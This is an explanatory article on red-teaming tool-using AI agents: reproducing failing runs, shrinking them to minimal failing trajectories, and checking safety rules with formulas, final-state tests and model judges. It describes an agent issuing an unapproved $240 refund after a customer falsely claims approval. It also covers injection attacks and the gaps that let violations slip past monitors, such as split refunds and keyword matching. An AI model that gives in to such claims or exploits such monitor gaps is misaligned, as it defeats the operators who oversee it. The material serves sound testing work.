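# Red-teaming AI agents by finding and shortening failing trajectories

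## What a minimal failing trajectory is

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. Software around the model carries out each decision, such as a database query, a web search or a payment, and returns the result so the model can make the next one, often dozens of times before a task ends. Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make such a system do something it must never do. When they succeed, they have a record of a long run, most of which usually has nothing to do with the failure. A minimal failing trajectory is a shortened version of that run that still produces the same failure, but no longer does if any one of its remaining parts is removed.

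Programmers have shortened failing inputs automatically since about 2000. Shortening an agent's failing trajectory is harder because the agent may act differently when run twice from the same point, and because each of its actions depends on what came before.

### Agents, tool calls and trajectories

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes an agent as a reactive system that repeatedly observes its environment, updates its internal state and acts. The harness consists of the prompts, tools and control code that keep this loop going. An agent is the model and its harness together, so a tester treats the same model with a different prompt or set of tools as a different agent.

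A tool call is a step at which the agent does something beyond producing text. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a language for writing rules about agent runs, records each call's tool name, arguments, result and position in the run. For a refund, these would be the name of the refund tool, the order number and amount, the payment system's reply, and the step at which the agent made the call.

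A trajectory, or trace, is the ordered sequence of steps (a1, o1, ..., aT, oT), where a1 is the agent's first action, o1 is the observation that came back, and T is the number of steps. Actions include messages as well as tool calls, and observations include whatever a customer types. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent as a stochastic policy, meaning that the task and the steps so far determine only the probabilities of the next action. A trajectory is therefore one sample out of many possible runs. It doesn't show the failure rate, which is the share of repeated runs from one starting point that end in the same failure.

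These records are long. According to Huo and colleagues, agents that resolve reported issues in software projects often take more than 40 steps, and the raw record of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (word fragments), most of them irrelevant to any given failure. The coding agent that Shen and colleagues studied averaged 61 steps.

### The running example

For example, a shop might have a customer-service agent that can look up orders, read notes from staff and issue refunds. The agent may not refund more than $100 unless a manager's approval for that order appears earlier in the run. In one run, it refunds $240 with no earlier approval for that order.

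Eight events precede the refund, and a tester can remove any of them from the history. Event 3 is an old approval for another order. In event 6, the customer says in a message that a manager has approved the refund. The other six are routine and don't affect how often the agent breaks the rule. When the agent continues from a history that contains both event 3 and event 6, it breaks the rule in 60% of runs, compared with 5% when either or both are missing.

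The minimal failing trajectory is thus event 3, event 6 and the refund. The two percentages alone do not establish why the agent failed. Saying that it believed the customer because the old approval looked like confirmation would be a diagnosis, which is a claim about which part of the run caused the failure and why.

### Why the violation has a place in the run

The refund rule is a safety requirement in the technical sense, because it states what must never happen. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the standard definition, which treats a requirement as the set of runs that satisfy it. The requirement is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning such that any run starting with the same steps also violates it. Once the agent has paid out $240 without an approval, the run violates the refund rule whatever the agent does later. The payment is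 what Alpern and Schneider call "an identifiable point" at which the bad thing happens.

A liveness property, by contrast, requires that something good eventually happens, and every finite beginning of a trajectory can be continued in a way that satisfies it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on controlling agents at runtime, uses the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. The confirmation could still arrive at the next step, however long it has been missing.

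Real agents do stop, so a checker can settle an "eventually" rule at the end of the run, as Elkoussy and Perez do. A violation of such a rule is hard to shorten because it consists of something that never happened. Cutting a run off right after the payment, for example, makes it appear to fail the confirmation rule. With a safety requirement, the tester can discard everything after the violation without losing the failure, and then only has to shorten the steps before it.

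Many requirements mix the two kinds. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so in principle a tester can always split a mixed one. For example, "A manager approves the order, and no large refund goes out before that" requires that the approval eventually happen. The shop's rule keeps only the prohibition, so an agent that never refunds anybody complies with it.

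### From transcripts to a procedure

In unstructured testing, people try whatever inputs they see fit and keep the whole transcript when something goes wrong. Ordinary agent testing is similar, according to Huo and colleagues. There is no accepted standard for when a set of tests is enough, so practitioners rely on edge cases, sampled trajectories and failure thresholds that they choose for each project. Logging platforms show developers every tool call, but developers rarely turn what they notice into automatic tests. Huo and colleagues are writing about software testing in general, not red-teaming, but they cite a count from open-source agent projects in which only about 7 to 8% of tests address the whole group of requirements that includes security, privacy and policy compliance.

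A single transcript also doesn't show whether the failure comes from a real defect, chance in sampling, a quirk of the environment, or some mixture. In the refund case, the agent fails one time in twenty without event 6 and more than half the time with it, but a single failing transcript looks equally bad either way.

The structured alternative has five stages.

1. State the requirement so that a checker (a program, a model or a person) can decide whether a trajectory violates it. For the refund rule a short program is enough.
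2. Make the run repeatable, run it many times from the same starting point and count the failures.
3. Search for violating runs by varying the messages, documents and tool results that reach the agent, instead of waiting for a violation to turn up.
4. Shorten a failing run by deleting events and running the agent again, and keep a deletion only if the same failure persists.
5. Test the cause by changing one surviving event while leaving the others alone, and see whether the failure rate moves.

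In the fourth stage, "the same failure" means a violation that matches the original on features the tester chose in advance. For the refund, these might be the rule broken, the tool used and the order involved. Without this condition, a shortened run in which the agent sends money to the wrong account would count as a successful shortening, even though it is a different failure.

### Where test reduction comes from

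In July 1999, the Mozilla project had more than 370 unsimplified bug reports and was offering rewards to volunteers who simplified them. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) automated this work with delta debugging, which repeatedly deletes parts of a failing input and tests what is left. Its standard algorithm, ddmin, tries large chunks before small ones. Earlier work had used delta debugging to find which code changes made a program fail. The 2002 paper applied it to inputs for a compiler and several Unix utilities, and to a recorded session of 95 user actions that crashed the Mozilla browser. ddmin replayed smaller and smaller selections of those actions until three remained: pressing Alt+P, pressing the mouse button on "Print", and releasing it. The original bug report had also mentioned the page margins, which turned out to be irrelevant.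 At about the same time, QuickCheck, a tool that tests programs on random inputs, gained a similar step. *SmartCheck* (Pike, 2014) recounts that Andy Gill added a function called "smaller", now "shrink", which proposes simpler values as well as leaving parts out. In a small example from that paper, random testing without shrinking produced failing inputs of just over 80 numbers on average, though two numbers are enough to cause the failure. Researchers have since applied delta debugging to language models. *DDOR* (2026) uses it to find the words that make a model refuse harmless requests, and *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses it to cut down the worked examples in a prompt.

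The Mozilla case is a close precedent for shortening an agent run, because a browser session is also a sequence of actions. But the Fuzzing Book's *Reducing Failure-Inducing Inputs*, a teaching text, recommends delta debugging provided the test is deterministic and quick, and a test that involves a language-model agent is often neither.

Zeller and Hildebrandt distinguish several grades of "minimal". A global minimum is a failing selection of parts such that no smaller selection fails. Finding it by testing alone would require trying every subset, which means 256 subsets for the eight events of the refund case and about a trillion for a run of 40. The practical target is a 1-minimal result, in which removing any single remaining element makes the failure disappear. A smaller failing set may still exist, because sometimes the failure survives removing two elements together but not removing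 either one alone. A request and its reply are a likely example if the agent's software rejects a history that contains one without the other.

Whether an agent's failure has disappeared is a matter of degree. No deletion brings the refund failure rate down to zero, so the tester has to choose a threshold above which a trajectory still counts as failing. For any threshold between 5% and 60%, events 3 and 6 together are both the 1-minimal result and the global minimum.

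### Three short objects that are easy to confuse

Work on agent failures offers at least three things that are shorter than a transcript.

The smallest failing set is the smallest selection of events that still produces the failure. The events need not be consecutive. In the refund case, they are events 3 and 6.

The shortest prefix after which failure has become likely keeps every event of the original run up to that point, including any irrelevant ones. Suppose that customers rarely claim an approval. The probability of failure is then still low after event 5 and 60% after event 6, so this prefix contains six events, four of them irrelevant.

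The smallest repair is the smallest change that stops the run from failing. Replacing event 3 or event 6 with something harmless is enough, since either change lowers the failure rate to 5%.

The prefix is the right thing to measure for deciding when to abandon a run. Shen and colleagues measured it by repeatedly restarting an agent from intermediate points of a failed run, though their agents failed at coding tasks rather than at following safety rules. Their "point of no return" is the first step from which the chance of success, allowing for sampling error, stays at or below 15%. By this strict standard, if success means following the rule, the refund run has no point of no return before the refund itself, because 40% of the runs that contain both events still follow the rule.

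A larger failing set can need a smaller repair. The refund failure needs two events together, so changing either one repairs it. If either event had been enough by itself, there would be two failing sets of one event each, and the only repair would have to change both. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that looks for every smallest set of messages whose replacement makes a failed run succeed. The method distinguishes one repair that needs two changes from two repairs that each work alone. In tests with planted arithmetic errors, trying one message at a time found none of the repairs that needed two changes.

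Even "smallest repair" has more than one definition. *CausalFlow* (2026) prefers the repair that changes the fewest words in a single step. It compares the old and new text position by position, so adding one word at the start of a step can make a trivial edit look large. *TrajAudit* (2026) ignores the size of the change and looks for the earliest step whose replacement could have prevented the failure. Taken literally, that definition can select the agent's first reply. If the agent had passed the customer to a manager in that reply, it would have kept the shop's rule, but nobody would call the greeting the cause of the refund.

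## Stating the safety requirement so that a program can check it

A person can apply the shop's refund rule by reading the record of a run, but a program must be told exactly which records to read, what counts as a manager's approval, and what "earlier" means. Testers use three kinds of checker. One examines the state of the environment after the run, one applies a rule to the order of the agent's actions, and one is a second language model, called a judge, that reads the transcript.

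### Tests on the final state

A final-state test queries the environment once the agent has stopped. In the shop, it could look up every refund above $100 in the payment database and report any whose order has no approval. The test is quick and doesn't depend on what the agent claims to have done. It works well for requirements about results, such as "no customer record may be missing at the end."

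Testing only the final state works badly for requirements about order. If a manager approves the $240 refund an hour after the agent paid it, the database holds the same refund and the same approval as if the approval had come first. Only stored times would reveal the difference. The test also misses damage that the agent repaired before stopping, and actions that change nothing, such as reading a private file.

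*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) measured a gap of this kind with agents that work on hospital records. The study put a single error into each copy of a correct run, which gave 416 faulty runs. In 38 of them, the agent placed the same order as before but didn't look up a laboratory result that it had to check first. The benchmark's grader, which checks answers and submitted orders, accepted all 38.

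### Rules over the order of actions

The refund rule in words is: whenever the agent refunds more than $100 on an order, a manager must have approved that order earlier in the run. In past-time temporal logic, a notation for statements about what has happened so far, it becomes:

□ ∀o ∀x. ((refund(o, x) ∧ x > 100) → ◆ approved(o))

- □ means "at every step of the run".
- ∀o ∀x means "for every order o and every amount x".
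- refund(o, x) is true at a step where the agent refunds x dollars on order o, and approved(o) is true at a step where a manager approves order o.
- ∧ means "and", and → means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true as well".
- ◆ means "once in the past", that is, at this step or an earlier one. Each step here holds one event, so the approval has to come before the refund.

A program can check this formula in one pass through the trajectory. It adds an order to a list whenever a manager approves it, and at each refund above $100 it reports a violation if the refunded order isn't on the list.

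The letter o has to appear on both sides of the arrow. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested five general rules under which any earlier approval in the same run permits a risky action. Under such a rule, the old approval for another order (event 3 in the refund case) would permit the $240 payment.

A program that searches messages for the word "approved" would accept the customer's claim in event 6 as an approval, so approved(o) should be true only when a manager makes an entry in the approval system. Kekatos and colleagues recognised approvals by keyword and found that the keyword "ack" also matched the names of unrelated Slack tools. In another test, they checked whether the recipient of a payment came from a trustworthy source. A single planted line of text defeated the simple version of that check in 94 to 99% of the runs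 it would otherwise have flagged. They fixed this by accepting only recipients that the agent had obtained from a recorded lookup.

Even a correct formula fails if the log lacks the events the formula depends on. The five general rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that agents read. They also flagged 29.3% of 123 runs without an attack, and 79.2% of such runs in the banking tasks. The AgentDojo records contain no approvals, so every payment looked unapproved. On a second benchmark, three monitoring programs flagged the same 347 of 483 attacks, so the software that evaluated the formulas wasn't the problem.

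A program also applies rules literally, so an agent that pays the $240 as three refunds of $80 satisfies the formula. The tester would have to restate the rule in terms of the total refunded on an order. A rule can also be too strict. *trajectory-judge* (2026) reports a rule that required a fixed sequence of tool calls. The rule was written afterwards and kept out of the study's rule-based judge. It caught all 50 faults in which the agent used the wrong tool, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs that the study's checker had passed.

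### Models that read the transcript

A rule about tool names and arguments cannot determine whether an email discloses a trade secret in unfamiliar words. A judge can try, because it is given the requirement in plain language and interprets the text. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses programs to check tool arguments, results and changes of state, and a judge for violations that depend on meaning. *MENTOR* (2026), a system that blocks unsafe tool calls, combines the methods more closely. It uses temporal logic for the order of calls, separate constraints for their arguments, and a language model to label text so that the formal rules can refer to it.

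| Requirement | Final-state test | Rule over actions | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No customer record is missing at the end | Yes | Only if the log shows every deletion and restoration | Only if the transcript shows them, and with errors |
| No refund above $100 without an earlier approval for that order | Only if the database stores times | Yes, if the log includes approvals | Yes, with errors |
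| No message reveals a customer's medical history in any wording | No | No | Yes, with errors |

Judges make errors even where a simple program would not. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a judge read the full transcripts and the grading program's source code but still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the grading pipeline found by matching tool arguments. When the judge also had the server's logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two more false alarms.

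A judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it reads. Ghafouri had six judges assess correct and faulty runs separately, with instructions to examine each step. When they saw only the task and the final answer, they wrongly flagged 54% of the correct runs. Adding the tool calls lowered this to 39%, and adding the replies from the hospital system lowered it to 7%. Adding the agent's own reasoning didn't help overall and made the judges worse at noticing values that the agent had misreported. Together, judges and a rule-based checker caught 97% of the inserted errors. Since the study had used that same checker to select its correct runs, its results can't be used to estimate how often the checker raises false alarms.

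### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1% of runs break the refund rule, and a judge correctly classifies 95% of violating runs and 95% of clean runs. Among 10,000 runs, 100 break the rule, and the judge flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 clean runs, which is 495. Only 95 of the 590 flagged runs, or about 16%, actually break the rule.

Catching the last five violations would only slightly raise the share of alarms that are real, to 17%. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 49%.

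Current judges can do worse than this example. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice when an agent goes wrong without an attacker, using 596 trajectories that average 24 steps. On the 536 synthetic trajectories, the best-scoring judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged 87.5% of the unsafe runs and passed 75.7% of the safe ones. About three quarters of these runs are unsafe, so roughly 91% of the runs it flagged were unsafe. If only 1% of runs were unsafe, the same error rates would bring that figure down to about 3.5%. The prompt told the judge to lean towards "unsafe" when in doubt. This suits a tester who is worried about missing a violation, but it adds to the false alarms.

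A successful search improves these odds. If it raises the share of violating runs to 20% and the 95% judge's error rates stay the same, 83% of the judge's alarms are real. But the error rates may change, because a search that keeps every run that triggers an alarm also keeps clean runs that confuse the judge, and varying those runs tends to produce more like them. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues mathematically that a judge's error rates can depend on the trajectories it reads, so a tester can't in general carry them over from one agent to another. Its proposed remedy includes auditing a random sample, but nobody has yet tried the full procedure on real agent evaluations.

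An alarm is therefore only a possible violation, and the tester should confirm it with a program or a person before shortening the run. Shortening a run that raised a false alarm would only produce a short text that misleads the judge. Asking the same judge again is weak confirmation, because it may well misread the transcript in the same way. A random sample of runs without alarms is also worth reading, to estimate how many violations the judge misses.

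### What counts as the same failure

Before the first deletion, the tester should write down exactly which features a shortened run must share with the original. For the refund, three are enough:

- the rule broken: a refund above $100 without an earlier approval for that order;
- the action: a completed call to the refund tool;
- the object affected: the order that received the $240.

The word "completed" means that attempts do not count. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* counts only actions that the agent executed, not those that it only proposed or that a safeguard blocked.

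If the checker accepts any violation, the shortening procedure can create a new one. Suppose that the history also contained a $150 refund on the other order, and that the manager had approved this refund in event 3. Deleting event 3 would leave the refund without an approval. The checker would still report a failure, so the procedure could then delete the customer's message and the $240 refund. The only refund left would be the $150 one, which was approved in the original history. A criterion that names the order with the $240 refund would reject this result.

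Software testers have met similar problems. *Easing Maintenance of Academic Static Analyzers* (2024) describes shortening C programs that crash an analysis tool. The shortened program must still compile and cause the same internal error, identified by its name and message. *Automatic Test-Case Reduction in Proof Assistants* (2022) deals with scripts that print "bug remains" when a fault is present. A shortening tool that could edit the script might reduce the whole file to a line that prints those words, so the paper's tool leaves the script alone. The equivalent precaution for an agent is to protect the instructions that state the refund rule. If the shortening procedure deletes them, the agent may break a rule it was never given, and the shortened run will no longer show the original problem.

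A criterion can also be too narrow. If it required a refund of exactly $240 and the same wording in the agent's reply, a continuation that refunded $235 on the same order would count as a different failure. The procedure would then keep irrelevant events because removing them changed the refund amount or the wording.

The features should come from tool calls wherever possible, because judges are poor at naming the type of a violation. In *HINTBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 59 out of 100 at finding the risky steps, with a tolerance of three steps either way. It scored 46 when it also had to name the category from a list of five, and 36 when it had to choose from twelve finer types. Trained human readers scored 82 and 73 on the two naming tasks. A shortening procedure that compared the judge's labels would therefore often reject a deletion that preserved the failure, or accept one that left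 a different failure with the same label.

### Deriving checks from policies and tool schemas

Organisations usually write their rules in ordinary prose, and somebody has to turn them into checks. The five categories in *HINTBench* are a useful list to go through:

- Goal: the user asks for a comparison of hotels, and the agent books one.
- Capability: the agent tries to edit a document although it has permission only to read it.
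- Factual: a tool returns a price of $120, and the agent reports $90.
- Procedural: the agent transfers money without first confirming the recipient and the amount.
- State: an email fails to send, and the agent tells the user that it went out.

The refund rule is procedural. Programs can check most capability and procedural requirements, along with factual and state errors that involve a number or a status code. Goal violations often need a judge, because they depend on what the user meant to authorise.

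*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) automates the writing of such checks. It reads the written policy and the tool schemas, which specify each tool's inputs and outputs, and generates constraints that apply to every run. It then adds constraints for each particular run based on what has happened in that run. For example, if a tool lists a shop's T-shirts, a constraint counts the available ones and compares the total with the number the agent reported. Each constraint has a guard, which determines whether the constraint applies at a given step, and an assertion, which the step must satisfy if it does. Code evaluates some assertions and a language model evaluates the others. The system logs every violation with its evidence, and a judge uses the log to choose the step at which the run became unrecoverable.

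Annotators marked that step by hand in 115 failed runs, taking an average of 20 to 24 minutes per run. On the 29 customer-service runs, a judge without the log chose the right step 32.2% of the time, and the best version of AgentRx did so 54.0% of the time. That version generated its constraints from the whole run; versions that generated them step by step were right at most 41.4% of the time. On incident-response runs, accuracy rose from 80.9% to 83.3%. On 44 long web and file tasks, accuracy did not improve, although step-by-step constraints helped somewhat when Barke and colleagues excluded runs of more than 50 steps.

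The constraints therefore help a judge locate an error in fairly short runs that follow a written policy, but the evidence is limited, since the largest gain is about six runs out of 29. Every run in the collection had failed, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the constraints flag successful runs. A tester needs to know this false-alarm rate before using the constraints to search for rare violations.

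Testers can also generate tests from written policies. *Inverting the Shield* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits policies into single prohibitions, so that "Do not distribute drugs or firearms" becomes two rules, and translates each into a logical description of a violation. It links the people, objects and actions in these descriptions into a graph, takes random paths through the graph, and has a language model turn each path into a harmful request. The sources were 16 policies from nine AI companies and four Chinese regulatory documents. The method produced 28,660 requests for $70.52, with at least one for every policy clause, and each request can be traced to the clause it targets. The logical translation only slightly raised the share of requests that matched the policies, from 88.9% to 92.9%. The requests are single messages to a chatbot, and the logical descriptions do not specify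 the order of steps. Someone testing agents could reuse the link from clause to test, but would have to add conditions such as "earlier in the run".

It is unclear how far to trust an automatic translation. Lu and colleagues report that 92% of theirs were correct, but another language model did the grading. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and finds that language models produce valid syntax more than 90% of the time but often get the meaning wrong. Its starkest figures come from a benchmark that compares each translation with a correct one, where GPT-4o wrote valid syntax in 96.1% of cases but captured the right meaning in 24.8%. The best model with extra training reached 34.2%. These percentages may not carry over to short safety rules written by newer models, since the benchmark concerns planning problems and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The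 survey also rates the evidence for seven of its nine main claims as very low in certainty. Still, a checker with the wrong formula can report "no violation" when the agent has broken the intended rule.

In the refund formula, such a mistake can be as small as one symbol. Replacing ◆ with ◇, which means "now or at some later step", would let the manager approve the refund after the agent has paid it. Both versions are valid formulas, and both give the right answer on a run with no approval. A tester can tell them apart by writing a few short trajectories with known answers: an approval before the refund, an approval after it, an approval for another order, a customer's claim of approval, and a $240 refund in three parts. Only the first should pass, and the last will also expose the gap in the original formula.

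## Making a run repeatable and measuring how often it fails

Once a checker has flagged the $240 refund, the tester needs to know how often the agent would issue it again. The tester has to put the agent back in the same situation and run it enough times to estimate a failure rate.

### What to record

For the shop's agent, a tester should save:

- the exact version of the model, which may change while its public name stays the same;
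- the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how readily the model picks a token other than the likeliest one;
- every prompt, including the instructions and tool descriptions that the harness adds, and the version of the harness itself;
- every tool call, with its arguments and full result;
- the state of the environment, here the order and payment databases, at the start and after each change;
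- the time on the clock, because a refund that was allowed on Monday may be too late on Friday;
- the replies of outside services, such as the payment provider, or a test copy of the service.

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents SymTrace, a system that saves most of this for groups of agents working together. Its "replay bundle" holds the task, the starting state, the configuration, and every request to a model or tool with its result. It also stores the order of events, since agents working in parallel could have acted in a different order. The record is still incomplete, because readers can't confirm from the logs which revision of the model produced the responses. The experiments requested it by the name deepseek-v4-flash from a service that runs on somebody else's servers.

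Tool results can be wrong about the state of the environment, so they can't replace a record of it. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) describes a program-repair agent with a bug that kept its edits from reaching the code, although the editing tool reported success. The paper's debugger saves a copy of the agent's working files after every tool call, which makes such a mismatch visible.

### Three ways to run it again

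**Playing back recorded results.** The tester restarts the agent's software and answers its requests from the log. No money moves, and the run is quick and exact. This is useful for checking whether a corrected checker now flags the run, or whether the harness still handles a particular reply correctly. But if the model's replies also come from the log, the agent refunds $240 every time, so the replay can't measure the failure rate. If the model is live and only the tool results come from the log, the agent may make a request that the log doesn't cover. SymTrace compares each request with the recorded one and stops at the first difference, so it never returns a result recorded for a different request.

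To **re-execute recorded actions**, the tester runs the recorded tool calls in a fresh copy of the environment, without the model. *VERSE* (2026) replays recorded steps and checks the outcome against the task's own tests. In the shop, this would confirm that the payment system allows the refund. It would also make the customer's message (event 6) look irrelevant, because the recorded refund call still pays out $240 when the tester deletes that message, even though the live agent's failure rate without it is only 5%.

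**Restoring a state and letting the agent continue.** The tester restores the databases, the conversation and the clock to the moment before the refund, then lets the live agent act. Of the three methods, only this one can measure how often the agent breaks the rule from that point. The results are misleading when the restoration is incomplete. Luan and colleagues warn that a recorded success message recreates what the agent saw but not the change the tool made. Suppose the agent had opened a return form earlier in the run. If the tester restores only the conversation, the payment system may reject the refund because the form is missing, and the run passes for the wrong reason. Outside services can also respond differently in the re-run. In one SymTrace task, Wikipedia answered the original request but rejected the same request in the re-run because it had received too many requests.

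SymTrace plays back the log up to a chosen step and then lets the agents continue live. Luan and colleagues tested it on 536 failed runs by three multi-agent systems on web tasks. Human annotators had marked the step where each run went wrong. Continuing from that step reproduced the same failure in 80.78% of attempts, compared with 67.97% when restarting the whole task. All three attempts reproduced the failure in 52.43% of cases, compared with 41.42% for restarts.

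The advantage was larger when the playback preserved more history. In the 71% of cases where it covered only two or three events, the gain over restarting was about 10 percentage points. With nine or more events, the gain was about 26 points. Language-model judges decided whether two failures were the same. An audit of 72 of their decisions found five clear errors, all real reproductions that the judges had missed, so the true rates are probably slightly higher.

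### Why temperature zero does not make a hosted model deterministic

A hosted model often gives different outputs for the same input, even at temperature zero, where it always takes the most likely next token. This happens because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. In an example from the forum post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

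Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the company Thinking Machines that attributes most of the variation between identical requests to server load, rather than to parallel calculations finishing in a different order each time, which is a common explanation. A server processes requests from many customers together in a batch, and the batch size varies with traffic. A different batch size can change the order of the additions inside the model, which can slightly change the result. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that small change can decide which one the model picks, and every later step then starts from a different text.

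Luan and colleagues ran all their experiments at temperature zero, but on one task, three continuations from the same history gave three different answers. The agents had made no tool calls in between, so the environment couldn't have caused the difference.

Temperature zero can also be the wrong setting to test. If the shop runs its agent at a higher temperature, a test at zero measures the failure rate at a setting customers never encounter. It is better to test with the settings the shop uses and measure how much the results vary.

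### Estimating the failure rate

Suppose the tester restores the refund run to the moment before the payment and continues it 30 times, and the agent breaks the rule in 18 of them. The estimated failure rate is 18/30, or 60%. To show how uncertain this is, the tester can compute a 95% Wilson interval, the kind that Luan and colleagues use for their repair rates:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

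Here p is the observed rate (0.6), n is the number of runs (30), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The middle of the interval is 0.589 and the margin is 0.165, so the interval runs from 42% to 75%. If the tester repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. With ten times as many runs (180 failures in 300), the interval is only about three times narrower, from 54% to 65%.

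The original failing run should stay out of the count, since the tester chose it because it failed. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and share one underlying failure rate. Leftover database entries from one run can influence the next, and a model update halfway through would combine runs from two different agents in the same count.

Now suppose the tester removes event 6 and sees no failures in 30 runs. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

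(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If 30 runs pass without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 10%, and the exact bound is 9.5%. This is good evidence that the rate has dropped from 60%, but it is weak evidence that the agent is now safe, because at the running example's true failure rate of 5%, all 30 runs would still pass 21% of the time. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure.

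Shortening a run involves many such comparisons, and some deletions will look harmless by chance, so it needs stricter statistical rules than a single test.

### A failure that goes away is not a repair

With both events present, the shop's agent still follows the rule in 40% of continuations. A tester who runs it three times without changing anything has a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of seeing at least one acceptable run, and a 6% chance that all three are acceptable.

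Luan and colleagues measured this effect on their 536 failures. They restarted each task up to three times without telling the agents anything about what had gone wrong, and 6.90% of the cases ended in success. This is far below 78% because the tasks were hard. The agents had failed 536 of the 600 original runs. Two methods meant to correct errors did no better than plain restarts. Asking the agents to reflect on their failed answer succeeded in 4.29% of cases and adding a critic agent succeeded in 3.73%, but neither difference from plain restarts was statistically significant.

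Successful runs were also unstable. Luan and colleagues restarted each of 54 successful runs three times. Of the 162 new runs, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. A prompt change that had no effect would have looked harmful if someone had made it before these restarts.

A restart can succeed without fixing the original fault. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The original run failed because the web pages it retrieved didn't contain the weather records. A restarted run still lacked the records, but it answered 30% based on general historical patterns, and the benchmark accepted the answer.

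To show that a change repairs a failure, the tester should run the changed and unchanged versions the same number of times from the same restored state. Comparing the change with a placebo, an edit that should make no difference, is a stricter test because it also accounts for the effect of editing the run at all.

Luan and colleagues also tried a targeted repair, using rules and a judge to look for steps with visible symptoms, such as a broken task constraint or repeated actions that made no progress. SymTrace then restored the run to the suspicious step, added an instruction that addressed the symptom, and let the agents continue. A single attempt repaired 20.15% of the failures, compared with 3.73% when the intervention came at a random step and 1.31% at the last step. Because the agents had only one attempt, extra tries can't explain the gain over three restarts. But the random and last-step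 interventions didn't include evidence about the symptom, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of choosing the right step from that of giving better instructions.

### Tools for testing from a chosen point

A tester can script the earlier part of a conversation to examine the refund decision without waiting for the agent to reach it by chance. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) do this kind of scripting in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* with a mocked model, which returns replies written in advance. The test then switches to the real model, and an automatic check compares the recorded tool calls with the expected ones. In one example, the mocked model offers to scan a driver's car and reports that everything is fine. The driver then asks for winter tyres, and the test checks that the real model books the right appointment.

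In the shop example, the script would contain the old approval and the customer's claim, and the check would apply the refund rule. A single pass would mean little, so the test should run repeatedly and report the failure rate. If the mocked model also supplied the final decision, the test would cover only the harness. Kohl and colleagues at BMW and Amazon Web Services report faster diagnosis and cheaper testing, but they rely on their own observations, without a controlled comparison.

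AgentStepper lets a developer stop a coding agent before or after any model request or tool call. The developer can edit the prompt, the model's reply, the tool's arguments or its result, and then let the agent continue. Adding it to three existing agents required changing 39 to 42 lines of code in each. In a study with 12 participants, those who used it found the bug in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 12 for those who read ordinary logs. On questions about what an agent had done, the scores were almost equal, at 67% and 64%.

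The study is small, and most participants contributed two attempts to the bug count. They worked with recorded runs, so the result is evidence for the tool's summaries and file histories, but not for its ability to edit a live run. Both bugs were in the program surrounding the model, and Hutter and Pradel planted no misbehaviour by the model itself.

Neither tool determines where to intervene in a long run, and trying every step is expensive. Removing each step of a 60-step run in turn, and continuing 30 times after each removal, takes 1,800 continuations. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (Cha, Weon and Kang, 2026) describes a method that aims to predict which events matter before anyone pays for re-runs. The method turns a run into a graph of messages, tool calls and other events, and computes 13 features for each event, such as how central it is in the graph.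 A statistical model trained on earlier replays then ranks the events.

The measure of success is the share of truly influential events that the method ranks in the top five. On kinds of runs absent from the training data, it found 93% of them, compared with 73% for a simpler formula using the same features. "Zero-replay" means that the method needs no replays of the runs it ranks, although training it does require replays.

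These figures probably overstate how well the method would work on the refund case. Most of the runs were adapted from question-answering, summarisation and coding datasets, and every replay was deterministic, so the training data contain nothing like a failure rate that drops from 60% to 5%. The replays also removed only one event at a time, so they would miss two messages that can each cause the failure alone. Cha and colleagues trained a reduced version on 184 failed runs with human labels, and its first choice was the decisive step in 37% of the automatically generated runs and 24% of the hand-built ones. The ranking is useful for deciding which events to test first, but a low rank is not enough to rule an event out.

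### Failures in live systems

A tester can reset a sandbox, but not a customer's bank account or another company's server. By the time somebody investigates a failure involving these, the provider may have replaced the model and the outside services may have changed. They then have only the record of one run, which isn't enough to estimate how often the agent fails.

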